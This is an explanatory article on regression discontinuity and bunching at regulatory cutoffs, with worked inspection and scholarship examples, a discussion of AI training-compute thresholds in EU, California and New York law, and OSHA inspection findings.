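# Regression discontinuity and bunching at regulatory thresholds, including AI training-compute cutoffs

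## What cutoff rules are and why they help measure a rule's effect

Many laws apply only above a cutoff, or threshold, such as a number of employees, a tonnage of emissions or a sum of money. Since 2023, governments have also set cutoffs for artificial intelligence, based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Cutoffs help researchers measure a rule's effect because they put very similar cases under different rules. A firm with 49 employees is much like a firm with 50, but a law that starts at 50 binds only the larger one. Regression discontinuity (RD) is the statistical method that uses this comparison to estimate the rule's effect. Bunching is an unusual concentration of cases at or just below a cutoff, and it usually means that some parties have arranged their affairs to avoid the rule. Researchers study the two together because such avoidance can make the comparison invalid.

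### Why the obvious comparison misleads

Suppose a government wants to know whether a safety rule for firms with at least 50 employees prevents accidents. Comparing accident rates in covered firms and smaller firms could mislead, because the covered firms may run heavier machinery and record injuries more completely. They could therefore show more accidents per worker even if the rule prevents many. Legislators also aim rules at the riskiest parties, for good reasons, so whatever brought a firm under the rule may also cause its bad record. A researcher can adjust for differences such as machinery or industry, but only if somebody has measured them.

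Statisticians describe the difficulty in terms of potential outcomes. Each firm has an accident rate it would have under the rule, Y(1), and a rate it would have without the rule, Y(0). The rule's effect on that firm is Y(1) − Y(0). A firm is either under the rule or not, so researchers can observe only one of the two rates and cannot calculate the effect for any single firm. They can hope to estimate the average effect over many firms, but they need a believable stand-in for the outcome they cannot see.

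Cattaneo, Titiunik and Vazquez-Bare (2020), in *The Regression Discontinuity Design*, illustrate this with a scholarship. A college gives money to every applicant who scores 7 or higher on an entrance exam marked from 0 to 10, and wants to know whether the money helps students graduate. Some invented figures show what goes wrong. Say that 90 percent of scholarship holders graduate and 60 percent of the other students do. The gap is 30 percentage points. Scholarship holders are stronger students, though, and perhaps 85 percent of them would have graduated anyway. In that case the scholarship added 5 points, and the remaining 25 have nothing to do with it. Written out, with E standing for an average:

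E[Y | scholarship] − E[Y | none] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | scholarship] + (E[Y(0) | scholarship] − E[Y(0) | none])

The left side is the gap in graduation rates in the college's records. The first term on the right is the effect on those who got the money, and the bracket is the difference between the two groups that would have existed without it. The college cannot separate the two using its records, because E[Y(0) | scholarship], the 85 percent in the example, is the graduation rate the recipients would have had without the scholarship, which cannot be observed.

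A lottery would solve the problem because winners and losers would be alike on average, so the bracketed term would be about zero. But colleges rarely award scholarships by lottery, and legislatures hardly ever use one to decide which firms must obey a law.

### Cases on either side of a line

For the few students who score near the cutoff of 7, the exam works much like a lottery. A student who scored 6.9 and one who scored 7.0 differ by perhaps one lucky guess, but only the second gets the scholarship. The graduation rate of students just below 7 can therefore be used to estimate how those just above would have fared without the scholarship. If 68 percent of the students just below 7 graduate and 76 percent of those just above do, a reasonable estimate is that the scholarship raised the graduation rate of students near the cutoff by 8 percentage points.

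Here the exam score is the running variable, the measured quantity that determines whether a rule applies, and 7 is the cutoff. A running variable can also be a party's share of the vote, a household's poverty index or a firm's revenue.

The 8-point gain is a local effect, meaning that it applies only to students who scored about 7. In the invented figures, the average gain for all scholarship holders was only 5 points, because students who scored 9 or 10 were going to graduate anyway and the money changed less for them. A college thinking of lowering its cutoff to 6.8 would want the local effect, but one thinking of abolishing the scholarship would want the average for all holders, which a comparison at the cutoff does not supply. The same limit applies to regulation, where the firms that worry legislators most are often far above the threshold.

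The method began in 1960, when the psychologists Donald Thistlethwaite and Donald Campbell studied an award of this kind, an honorary certificate for students with test scores above a threshold. They imagined an experiment that would assign the award at random among students near the threshold, and proposed their analysis as a substitute for it (Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik, *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs*, 2024). Economists later based the method on a weaker assumption than "as good as random" assignment, which affects how they calculate the estimate, but the original intuition is still the easiest way to see why the method works. RD is now a standard tool across the social and biomedical sciences.

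### Why legislators draw lines

Legislators use cutoffs mainly to spare small parties a burden that would weigh more heavily on them than on large ones, and to keep the cost of administering the rule low. They don't write cutoffs into law to help researchers.

The argument about burden comes down to fixed costs. Bradford, in *Does Size Matter?*, an economic analysis of small-business exemptions in US law, invents a regulator that orders shoemakers to limit how high their basketball shoes let players jump. Each manufacturer has to find out what the rule requires and redesign its shoes, and this costs the same whether it sells a thousand pairs or a million. Only the extra material depends on sales. The average cost of compliance is therefore

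average cost = FC / size + f(size) / size

where FC is the fixed cost and f(size) the part that grows with the firm. The first term shrinks as the firm gets bigger. A fixed cost of $50,000 comes to $1,000 per worker in a firm of 50 and to $10 per worker in a firm of 5,000. Some costs also come in lumps. If a rule demands one portable toilet for every 50 workers, Bradford points out, a firm with a single worker cannot install a fiftieth of one. The benefits of regulation, meanwhile, tend to grow in proportion to the size of the firm. So a rule that is worth having overall can still cost more than it achieves among the smallest firms, and exempting them looks efficient.

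Bradford himself retreats from that conclusion once he includes the costs of operating an exemption, and he ends by saying that exemptions may or may not be efficient in a given case. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, adds that exempt firms can cause a disproportionate share of the harm, partly because the exemption draws harmful activity toward them. Legislators still exempt small firms. The Americans with Disabilities Act, for instance, covers employers only if they have at least 15 employees, and a set of French labor rules starts at 50.

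How much a cutoff rule costs to administer depends on what it measures. Firms already have head counts and balance sheets, whereas assessing how dangerous each firm is would require an inspection and probably a lawsuit. A 1981 US government survey, which Bradford cites, found that the most common measures in size-based rules were employees, operating revenue, assets and market share. All are crude guides to risk, but they let a firm work out for itself whether the law covers it.

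California's legislators had both motives in 2025, when they passed SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models. Their findings, reproduced in *California SB 53* (2025) by the legislative archive AGORA, include the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also told a state department to review the law's definitions every year and consider whether a developer can tell before training a model that the law will cover it, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can check the answer.

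### A line known in advance is a line parties can avoid

Those are sensible requirements for a legal definition, but they also give a party nearly everything it needs to stay on the side of the cutoff that suits it. A firm that knows where the cutoff is and can measure its own position exactly can choose where to stop.

An exam candidate, by contrast, can raise the likely score by studying harder but cannot choose 7.0 over 6.9. RD depends on parties being unable to fix the exact value of the running variable, even if they can strongly influence it. Suppose instead that the college lets anyone who scores 6.9 appeal for a higher mark. Persistent students appeal and many of them end up at 7.0, while the others stay at 6.9. Persistent students are probably more likely to graduate with or without a scholarship, so the jump in graduation at the cutoff now mixes the effect of the money with the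 effect of persistence. Researchers call this deliberate choice of side "sorting".

Regulated parties usually sort themselves below the cutoff. An owner who would otherwise employ 52 people, for example, stops at 49 to stay below it. The firms at 49 therefore include some that would have been that size anyway and some that held back, perhaps because they expected the rule to cost them most. The firms just above the line grew past it despite the rule, so comparing the two groups no longer isolates the rule's effect. In a survey of the method, Lee and Lemieux therefore treat its validity as a question about economic incentives, to be settled case by case by asking what a party gains from being on one side and how precisely it can get there.

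Kaplow's model of an exemption shows how the problem can arise without any cheating. Firms differ in efficiency, and the rule applies only to those whose output exceeds a set quantity. In the main case of interest, the most efficient firms produce well above the threshold and accept regulation, the least efficient would produce less than the threshold anyway, and those in between cut their output to exactly the exempt level. This clustering is not necessarily bad for society, because a firm that produces less to avoid a pollution rule also pollutes less. In some versions of the model, firms have too little incentive to shrink.

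The cutoffs that work best for regulators and regulated parties may therefore be the least useful to researchers. This conflict is weaker when parties cannot control the running variable closely or have too little at stake to try. When parties do stay below the cutoff to avoid the rule, the size of the cluster there is still informative, because it reflects how much they would give up to escape the rule.

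### Training compute, the running variable in AI law

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs the model on data and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the model's outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals.

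FLOP here means a total number of operations, though the same letters often describe a chip's speed in operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centers, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, one chip completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 of these chips running for a week, or 5,300 running for ten weeks. In practice it would take longer, because chips seldom reach their rated speed.

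The number 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and each step up in the exponent multiplies it by ten. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run costs roughly $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26. Those figures assume a low rental price for chips in 2024 and leave out staff and earlier experiments. They also go out of date, because the computation a dollar buys has doubled about every two years.

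Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", according to the July 2026 text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and New York will use the same definition from January 1, 2027, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

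Lawmakers use training compute as a stand-in for capability, meaning what a model can do, and through capability for the harm it might cause. This approach is based on scaling laws, regularities that researchers have found in past training runs. As compute goes up, a model's prediction error falls fairly predictably, and models with lower error tend to do better at practical tasks. More capable models can do more damage in the wrong hands, and more people come to rely on them. Each of these relationships is approximate. Heim and Koessler, who favor compute cutoffs, call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" and would use it only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given capability with less compute each year, so a fixed cutoff comes to correspond to more capable models.

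Compute is a convenient basis for a cutoff. A developer can estimate it from its plans before training starts, and the companies that rent out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model. Capability tests would track danger more closely, but they need a finished model, and their results depend on how hard the testers try. Training with more compute also costs more, so a high cutoff leaves out most startups and universities.

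Heim and Koessler argue that another advantage of compute cutoffs is that they are hard to circumvent. With a given design and training method, a developer that uses less compute gets a weaker model, so it cannot escape the rule and keep the capability. This argument is persuasive for large reductions but much weaker near the cutoff, which is where RD needs the comparison to hold. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP could trim it to 0.99 × 10^25 by giving up about 6 percent of the compute. The compute behind leading models grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, and at that pace 6 percent is roughly two weeks of growth. The developer would also know its total before the run began, more precisely than any exam candidate can predict a score.

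## How a regression discontinuity design estimates an effect

Suppose a labor agency gives every industrial site a risk score and inspects each site that scores 100 or more. Over the following year, the inspected sites average 6.0 injuries per 100 workers, and the others average 3.5. The agency chose the inspected sites because they were dangerous, so the difference of 2.5 does not measure the effect of inspections.

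A researcher using RD instead compares injury rates just below and just above a score of 100. In this invented example, the rate climbs to 5.0 as scores rise toward 100, and it drops to 4.2 as scores fall toward 100. The estimated effect of inspection is the difference, 4.2 − 5.0 = −0.8, or eight fewer injuries per 1,000 workers. So inspections prevent injuries, at least at sites that score about 100, even though they first seemed to do harm.

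### What the jump measures

This is a sharp RD, because crossing the cutoff always changes treatment. Every site at or above 100 gets an inspection and no site below it does. Write X for the score, c for the cutoff and Y for the injury rate, with Y(1) and Y(0) again standing for a site's rate with and without the rule. The estimand, meaning the quantity the researcher wants to know, is the average effect among sites exactly at the cutoff:

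τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = c]

The records cannot show this effect directly, but they do show the average injury rate at each score, and from those averages a researcher can work out

lim(x↓c) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↑c) E[Y | X = x]

The first term, here 4.2, is the value the average approaches as scores fall toward the cutoff. The second, 5.0, is the value it approaches as scores rise toward the cutoff.

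The two expressions are equal if neither average potential outcome, E[Y(1) | X = x] or E[Y(0) | X = x], jumps at the cutoff. This is the continuity assumption. All sites above 100 are inspected, so their observed average is the average of Y(1), and by continuity its limit at 100 is E[Y(1) | X = c]. All sites below 100 are uninspected, so by the same reasoning the limit of their average is E[Y(0) | X = c]. Subtracting the second limit from the first gives τ. Cattaneo and Titiunik (2022), in their review *Regression Discontinuity Designs*, credit this result to Hahn, Todd and van der Klaauw (2001).

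Continuity is a fairly mild thing to assume. Sites that score 120 can be much more dangerous than sites that score 80, as long as the danger rises gradually and doesn't leap at 100. If it does leap, the estimate absorbs the leap:

observed jump = effect of inspection + jump in Y(0)

Sorting can cause such a jump. If sorting meant that sites just above 100 would have had 0.5 fewer injuries than sites just below it anyway, the −0.8 estimate would combine a real effect of −0.3 with an existing difference of −0.5 between the sites.

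Researchers cannot test the assumption directly, because nobody observes Y(0) above the cutoff, but they can look for signs that it fails. If sites just above 100 are suddenly older or larger than sites just below, something other than inspection has changed. Researchers can also look at outcomes that the rule should not affect. Cattaneo and Titiunik describe a study by Ludwig and Miller of Head Start, a US program for poor children. In 1965 the 300 poorest counties received help in applying for its funds. Ludwig and Miller compared child mortality in counties on either side of that cutoff, then repeated the comparison for causes of death that Head Start could not have influenced and found no distinguishable jump.

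### From the records to an estimate

Researchers usually begin by dividing the scores into narrow bins and plotting the average outcome in each bin against the score. With bins of five points, the injury rate in the example rises from about 4.1 among sites scoring 80 to 85 to about 4.9 among those scoring 95 to 100, drops to about 4.4 in the next bin, and then climbs again. A reader can see the drop and judge whether it stands out from the ordinary variation between bins. But that judgment can depend on how the plot is drawn. Cattaneo and Titiunik cite an experiment in which participants drew different conclusions from plots of the same underlying model when only the plotting method changed.

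The next decision is the bandwidth, h, which is the distance from the cutoff within which the researcher uses cases. With a bandwidth of 20, only sites scoring between 80 and 120 count. A narrow bandwidth keeps the comparison close but leaves few sites, so chance has a large influence on the answer. A wide one brings in more sites, but the researcher then has to describe the relationship between score and injuries over a longer stretch, where a simple description is more likely to be wrong. Cattaneo and colleagues give the usual way to balance the two, which is to minimize the estimate's mean squared error. For the straight-line method described below, this is approximately

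MSE ≈ h⁴B² + V / (nh)

Here n is the number of cases, B depends on how sharply the relationship curves near the cutoff, and V depends on how noisy the outcomes are. The first term is the squared bias, which grows quickly as the bandwidth widens. The second is the variance, which shrinks. Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives

h = (V / 4B²)^(1/5) × n^(−1/5)

The formula therefore gives a wider bandwidth when outcomes are noisier, and a narrower one when there is more curvature or more data. The bandwidth shrinks slowly as n grows, so a researcher with 32 times as many cases would only halve it. Software estimates B and V from the data. Using a formula also stops researchers from trying several bandwidths and reporting the one with the most striking result.

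Within the bandwidth, the researcher fits one straight line to the sites below the cutoff and another to the sites above it. Each line is the choice of a and b that minimizes

Σ K((Xᵢ − c)/h) × (Yᵢ − a − b(Xᵢ − c))²

where i runs over the sites on that side. The function K sets how much each site counts. A common choice is a triangular weight, which is largest at the cutoff and falls steadily to zero at the edge of the bandwidth, so that with h = 20 a site scoring 110 counts half as much as one scoring 100. Because the formula measures scores from the cutoff, the intercept a is the height of the line at exactly 100. Subtracting the intercept below from the intercept above gives the estimate.

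Comparing average injury rates within the bandwidth, without fitting the lines, would mix the effect at the cutoff with the change in injury rates as scores rise. In the example, suppose the injury rate rises by 0.05 per point of score below the cutoff and by 0.06 above it, with scores spread evenly near 100.

| Comparison | Estimated effect on injuries per 100 workers |
|---|---|
| Averages of all sites | +2.5 |
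| Averages of sites within 20 points of the cutoff | +0.3 |
| Averages of sites within 5 points of the cutoff | −0.5 |
| Heights of the two fitted lines at the cutoff | −0.8 |

Even within 20 points of the cutoff, sites above it are riskier on average than sites below it, by enough to hide the benefit of inspection. The lines remove that difference because they estimate the outcome for both groups at the same score, the cutoff.

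Researchers used to fit fourth- or fifth-degree polynomials to all their data, which can give badly wrong estimates. A high-order polynomial tends to swing up and down near the ends of the range it covers, a problem called Runge's phenomenon. Because researchers fit each side separately, the cutoff is an end of the range for both curves, so the estimate comes from the least reliable point on each. Distant cases also have too much influence. A handful of sites scoring 20 can tilt the curve at 100, though they provide almost no information about sites there. Cattaneo and Titiunik, who cite a 2019 critique by Gelman and Imbens, recommend such curves only for drawing the plot. For the estimate, they suggest fitting a straight line near the cutoff by default, or sometimes a low-order curve.

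### How sure the estimate is

An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It is valid if the fitted line is the true relationship, but in RD the line only approximates a relationship that is probably curved. The bandwidth formula allows some bias to reduce noise, and this bias shifts the center of the interval away from the true effect. In a rough calculation, Cattaneo and Titiunik find that a 95 percent interval would contain the true effect only about 80 percent of the time.

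The standard repair is to estimate the bias, usually by fitting a slightly more flexible curve, and subtract it. The bias estimate is itself uncertain, so the interval also has to widen:

(τ̂ − B̂) ± 1.96 × √(V̂ + Ŵ)

In this formula, τ̂ is the estimated effect, B̂ is the estimated bias (not the curvature constant from the bandwidth formula), V̂ is the usual variance, and Ŵ is the extra variance from estimating the bias. If the inspection estimate has a standard error of 0.30, the uncorrected interval runs from −1.39 to −0.21, which seems to rule out zero. If the estimated bias is −0.10 and the standard error rises to 0.36, the corrected interval runs from −1.41 to +0.01, so the agency could no longer be confident that inspections helped.

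Armstrong and Kolesár propose instead setting a limit on how sharply the true relationship can bend, then widening the confidence interval enough to cover the worst case within that limit. The weakness of this method is that the researcher has to choose the limit, and Cattaneo and Titiunik object that this amounts to choosing the bandwidth by hand.

The choice matters most when few cases lie near the cutoff. Economists seldom face that problem. A survey of 110 RD studies in economics, reported in *Small Study Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Swartzentruber and Kaizar, 2024), found a median sample of 21,561. Swartzentruber and Kaizar simulated much smaller studies, some with only about ten cases near the cutoff, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true effect. The bias correction usually improved coverage only slightly and made the intervals much wider. With fewer than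 about 60 cases near the cutoff, they generally prefer the uncorrected interval with a fairly wide bandwidth, and they recommend the worst-case method when coverage must be exact. The usual advice to correct for bias therefore suits large datasets better than small ones.

A dataset with many rows can also contain less evidence than it appears to. If one company owns 40 of the sites and runs them all the same way, they provide less information than 40 unrelated sites would. Researchers routinely adjust standard errors for such clusters, though *Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs with Clustered Data* (2026) notes that the practice has had little formal theory behind it.

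### When crossing the cutoff only changes the odds

Real agencies run out of inspectors and also visit low-scoring sites after complaints. Suppose the chance of inspection is 0.10 just below a score of 100 and 0.50 just above it. The design is then fuzzy, because crossing the cutoff raises the probability of treatment but does not determine whether a site is treated.

The jump of −0.8 in injuries still has a meaning. It is the effect of scoring above the line, which researchers call the intention-to-treat effect, and an agency deciding whether to keep its scoring system might want just that. But it understates what an inspection does, since only 40 in every 100 sites had their treatment changed by crossing. The fuzzy estimand divides one jump by the other:

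τ(fuzzy) = jump in average outcome / jump in probability of treatment = −0.8 / (0.50 − 0.10) = −2.0

An inspection prevents 2.0 injuries per 100 workers, on this reckoning, among the sites that receive one because they crossed the line.

Sites near the cutoff fall into three groups according to how they respond to it. About 10 percent would be inspected on either side, say because workers complained, and 50 percent would not be inspected on either side. The remaining 40 percent are "compliers", which are inspected only if they score 100 or more. Crossing the cutoff changes nothing for the first two groups, so the whole −0.8 must come from the compliers (0.40 × (−2.0) = −0.8).

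That division leaves out a possible fourth group, the "defiers", which would get an inspection below the cutoff but not above it. The assumption that there are none is called monotonicity. If there were some, crossing the cutoff would take inspections away from them, and the effect of inspection on them would enter the calculation with the wrong sign. Researchers also need an exclusion restriction, the assumption that crossing the cutoff affects injuries only through inspection. Suppose the agency sends a warning letter to every site that scores 100 or more, and some managers fix their machinery in response. Part of the −0.8 is then due to the letters, and dividing all of it by 0.40 overstates the effect of inspections.

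Monotonicity sometimes holds by design. In their practical guide, Cattaneo and colleagues analyze a Colombian program that pays university tuition for students from poor households who have high exam results. Among students with high enough results, the chance of receiving the money rose from zero to about 0.62 at the wealth cutoff. No ineligible student received the money, so there could be no defiers.

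The fuzzy estimate becomes unstable when the jump in treatment is small. If crossing the cutoff raised the chance of inspection by 0.02, and injuries fell by 0.04, the ratio would be −2.0 again. But sampling error could easily turn the 0.02 into 0.01 or 0.04, which would change the ratio to −4.0 or −1.0. Cattaneo and colleagues advise researchers to check the jump in treatment first. They suggest that its F-statistic, which measures how clearly the jump stands out from noise, should be at least 20. If it is lower, the researcher should report only the intention-to-treat effect.

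### Treating the cutoff as a small experiment

The continuity approach is the most common, but some researchers go back to the older idea that the cutoff works like a lottery. In the local-randomization framework, they choose a window around the cutoff and assume that chance decided which side each case in the window fell on. They can then analyze those cases as if they came from an experiment, by comparing the average outcomes above and below the cutoff.

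Besides chance assignment, this requires that the running variable be unrelated to the potential outcomes inside the window, so that injury rates are flat on each side of the threshold and differ between the sides only because of the rule. Cattaneo and colleagues give the example of a close election. Even if a coin toss decided the winner, donors might look at the published vote shares and give more to a party that got 50.5 percent than to one that got 49.5. The vote share would then affect the next election through donations as well as through winning.

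The practical guide applies both approaches to US Senate elections from 1914 to 2010 to estimate how much winning a seat adds to the Democratic vote share in the next election for that seat. Fitting lines gives an estimate of 7.4 percentage points, with an interval from 4.1 to 10.9. Comparing the 57 races that Democrats won by up to 2.5 points with the 63 they lost by up to 2.5 gives 9.2 points, with an interval from 5.7 to 12.6. Both estimates are large, but the second probably includes some of the tendency for states that lean Democratic in one election to do so in the next, which comparing averages does not remove.

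Local randomization is attractive because it allows exact tests with very few cases. Suppose five sites fall inside the window. The three inspected sites have injury rates of 4.0, 4.4 and 4.6, and the two uninspected sites have rates of 5.1 and 5.3. To test whether chance could explain the gap, a researcher starts with the "sharp null hypothesis" that inspection made no difference at any site. Each site would then have had the same injury rate on either side of the cutoff, and only the labels "inspected" and "uninspected" would be random. There are 10 ways to pick three sites out of five, and the researcher calculates the gap in average injury rates for each. The actual arrangement gives the largest gap in favor of inspection, because the inspected sites are the three with the lowest rates. Under the hypothesis, a gap that large has a probability of 1 in 10, which is the p-value.

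This calculation does not require a large sample, but a small sample limits how low the p-value can be. With the example's five sites split three and two, it can never be below 0.10, however well inspections work. Four sites on each side allow 70 arrangements and a minimum p-value of about 0.014. Fifteen on each side allow more than 155 million arrangements, so researchers test a random selection of them.

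Choosing the window is the weak point, because even an exact test relies on the assumption about the window being right. Cattaneo and colleagues recommend choosing it using characteristics fixed before the rule took effect, such as a site's age. The researcher widens the window step by step and stops at the widest one where those characteristics still match on both sides. Swartzentruber and Kaizar had no such characteristics in their simulations and set the window by a minimum number of cases. With about 27 cases near the cutoff, their 95 percent intervals contained the true effect less than 85 percent of the time in nearly half of the situations they tried, because the injury-style trends inside the window were not flat.

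*Noise-Induced Randomization in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2020) shows that if a measurement contains random error of a known or estimable size, as a medical test might, the error itself can justify treating the assignment as partly random, so researchers have to assume less. Many running variables, however, contain no such error.

### Coarse and mismeasured running variables

The limits in the RD formula require scores that can be arbitrarily close to the cutoff. Head counts are whole numbers, so the closest a firm can be to 50 employees without reaching it is 49, and many firms share each value.

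Cattaneo and colleagues show how much this can reduce the evidence, using data from a Canadian university that put students on probation if their grade average fell below a set level. The records cover 40,582 students but only 429 distinct grade values, so for fitting lines the effective sample is about 429 cases, which is still plenty. They estimate that probation raised the next term's grades by 0.22 points when they use every student, and by 0.25 when they use only the average for each grade value.

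When the running variable takes only a few distinct values, the researcher has to guess how outcomes change between them. In the inspection example, if scores came only in whole numbers, comparing sites at 100 with sites at 99 would give 4.2 − 4.95 = −0.75, which is close to the true effect. If the agency scored in steps of ten, the nearest comparison would be with sites at 90, and the estimate would be only 4.2 − 4.5 = −0.3. Fitting a line can correct this only if the trend between 90 and 100 is straight, which the data cannot confirm. A researcher can also use the local-randomization approach and compare the nearest value on each side, but the estimate then includes any difference in outcomes that comes from the distance between those values.

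Measurement error causes a separate problem when the researcher's score differs from the one the agency used. If the agency's score predicts danger poorly but the agency inspects strictly according to it, RD still works, because the score decides who gets inspected. Dong and Kolesár (2021), in *When Can We Ignore Measurement Error in the Running Variable?*, surveyed RD papers in leading economics journals and found that 23 percent had a running variable measured with error, most often because of rounding or grouping.

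Suppose the researcher has only the scores that companies remembered in a survey. Some sites recorded at 98 really scored 101 and were inspected, and some recorded at 102 scored 99 and were not. The chance of inspection then rises gradually through a recorded score of 100 instead of jumping. *The Devil is in the Tails* (Pei and Shen, 2016) shows that even small continuous random error removes the jump completely. A researcher who fits two lines anyway will probably find some gap, but it may be larger or smaller than the true effect. *Estimating the Variance of Measurement Errors in Running Variables* (2017) points out that the researcher can't treat the design as fuzzy either, because a fuzzy design still needs a jump in the probability of treatment.

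According to Dong and Kolesár, researchers can treat a value recorded with small errors as the true value if it always puts a case on the correct side of the cutoff and average potential outcomes change smoothly with it. This estimates the average effect for cases *recorded* at the cutoff. If a rule is based on date of birth, for example, data with only the year of birth would give the average effect for people born in the cutoff year rather than on the cutoff day.

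The researcher may have to drop the cases nearest the cutoff to make sure that every remaining case is on the correct side. Economists call the result a doughnut. If remembered scores are never off by more than 3 points, dropping sites recorded within 3 points of 100 is enough. But those sites were the most informative, and the researcher now has to extend the fitted lines across the gap. If errors can be as large as 15 points, little data remains within a bandwidth of 20. If errors have no upper limit, no gap is wide enough, and the researcher needs either the original records or strong assumptions about how the errors are distributed.

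### Several rules at one cutoff

Legislators often reuse a convenient cutoff. If a score of 100 also triggers a higher insurance premium, sites just above 100 face both an inspection and a financial reason to prevent accidents. The injury rate still falls by 0.8 at the cutoff, but that is now the combined effect of the inspection and the premium, and refining the bandwidths or intervals cannot separate them. More generally, according to Cattaneo and colleagues, the design's assumptions fail if anything important besides the treatment changes abruptly at the cutoff. In a fuzzy design, the extra rule also violates the exclusion restriction, so the estimate of −2.0 per inspection would be wrong too.

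A legislature deciding whether to move the whole package to a different score needs only the combined effect. To learn about inspection alone, a researcher needs a time or place where only one of the rules applies at the cutoff. Suppose the premium began two years before the inspections, and the jump in injuries at a score of 100 was −0.3 during those years. Subtracting that from −0.8 leaves −0.5 for inspection. Economists call this method a difference in discontinuities. It relies on the premium having the same effect in both periods, and would mislead if, for example, managers responded more strongly to the premium once inspectors were also coming.

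### Effects away from the cutoff

All of these estimates apply to sites that score about 100. The agency may care more about sites that score 130, where an inspector might find worse hazards or managers who ignore advice. Those sites average 6.0 injuries with inspection, but the agency can't observe what they would average without it, because every site that scores 130 is inspected.

The lower line is an approximation fitted to sites scoring between 80 and 100, and nothing in the data supports extending it 30 points further, to a score of 130. If it were extended, rising by 0.05 per point, it would reach 6.5 and imply an effect of 6.0 − 6.5 = −0.5.

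Okamoto and Ozaki (2024), in *Bounds on Extrapolated Treatment Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, work out how much a researcher can learn from weaker assumptions. One such assumption is that, without inspections, riskier sites would have at least as many injuries as less risky ones. The uninspected rate at 130 would then be at least 5.0, the rate at the cutoff, so the effect there could be at most 6.0 − 5.0 = +1.0. The assumption sets no lower limit on the effect beyond what is physically possible. It is quite believable, but it isn't enough to determine whether inspecting a site at 130 helps or hurts.

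A second cutoff can narrow the range. For example, a neighboring region might have more dangerous industry and fewer inspectors, and start inspections at 150. Sites there that score 130 are uninspected and average 6.8 injuries, and rates are higher at higher scores. If the first region's sites would do no worse than these without inspection, their uninspected rate lies between 5.0 and 6.8, and the effect of inspecting them lies between −0.8 and +1.0. A single figure requires the stronger assumption that the gap between the two regions' uninspected rates is the same at every score, an assumption Okamoto and Ozaki attribute to a 2021 paper by Cattaneo and others. If the neighboring region averages 5.4 at a score of 100, the gap is 0.4, so the first region's uninspected rate at 130 would be 6.4 and the effect would be −0.4. Okamoto and Ozaki consider this assumption restrictive and hard to justify,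 and they suggest reporting the range alongside the single figure.

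## What cutoff studies have found about safety, disclosure and pollution rules

From 1999 to 2014, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used injury-rate cutoffs to choose workplaces for inspection, much as the labor agency in the inspection example used its risk score. OSHA also ran a lottery within the program, so researchers can compare the RD estimates with those from a randomized experiment on the same inspections. Other cutoff studies have examined publicity about safety violations, an audit rule for public companies and federal limits on air pollution.

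### Injury rates and OSHA inspections

Each year OSHA asked between 60,000 and 80,000 workplaces, mostly in hazardous industries, about the previous year's injuries. It used the answers to calculate each site's DART rate, the number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers that led to days away from work, restricted duties or a job transfer. OSHA put sites with rates above a cutoff on a primary inspection list and sites with somewhat lower rates on a secondary list, which many local offices never reached.

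Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, linked the surveys to OSHA's inspection records. For each site, they needed the rate that decided its place on the list and the rate four years later, in the first calendar year after the inspections. For example, injuries in 2002 determined inspections between April 2004 and August 2005, and the outcome was the DART rate in 2006. The data contain 154,808 pairs of rates from 61,702 workplaces.

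Simple comparisons give contradictory estimates of how inspections affect injuries. Sites above the cutoff later averaged 9.5 DART cases and sites below it averaged 5.1, which would suggest that inspections cause injuries. But the sites above the cutoff had averaged 19.1 cases before the inspections, which would suggest that inspections halve injuries. A site often crosses the cutoff after an unusually bad year, and its rate then tends to fall whether or not an inspector comes. Sites just below the cutoff have had almost as bad a year, so comparing them with sites just above it removes most of this effect.

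At the cutoff, the chance of an inspection under the program rose by 22.7 percentage points. Li and Singleton estimate that each inspection lowered the DART rate by 1.607 cases. The fuzzy formula connects the two figures:

jump in DART rate / jump in inspections = −0.365 / 0.227 = −1.607

The two reported figures imply a jump of −0.365. Near the cutoff, the DART rate after the inspections was about eight, so a reduction of 1.6 is about 20 percent.

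Both figures come from the same calculation, which does not adjust for differences between sites. After adjusting for year, state, industry and union activity, Li and Singleton find a jump of 22.4 points and an effect of −1.792. The abstract of Singleton and Li's 2017 conference paper gives the unadjusted 22.7 alongside the adjusted −1.792, which helps explain why accounts of the research differ.

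Several things make the comparison believable. Workplaces reported their injuries before OSHA set that year's cutoff, and Li and Singleton found no cluster of sites just below it. Industry and union activity did not jump at the cutoff, and neither did inspections prompted by accidents or complaints, which the program did not affect. OSHA also mailed warning letters to sites with high injury rates, but the threshold for letters was much lower, so sites on both sides of the primary cutoff received them.

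The size of the effect is less certain, because the unadjusted estimate has a standard error of 0.787 and a 95 percent interval from about −3.15 to −0.06. Li and Singleton found no significant effect on total recorded cases, or on cases with days away from work considered separately. In the second and third years after the inspections, the estimated effect on the DART rate was slightly above zero. The published version, Li and Singleton (2019), therefore reports a benefit only in the first year after the inspection cycle.

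The estimate also depends on the bandwidth. Widening it by half shrinks the adjusted effect from −1.8 to −1.1, which is no longer statistically significant. Splitting the data by industry gives −1.05 for manufacturing, +0.63 for health services and −0.12 for everything else, none of them significant. Weighted by the number of records, the three estimates average about −0.56, less than a third of the full-sample estimate. One likely reason is that the bandwidths for manufacturing and health services were about twice as wide as for the full sample.

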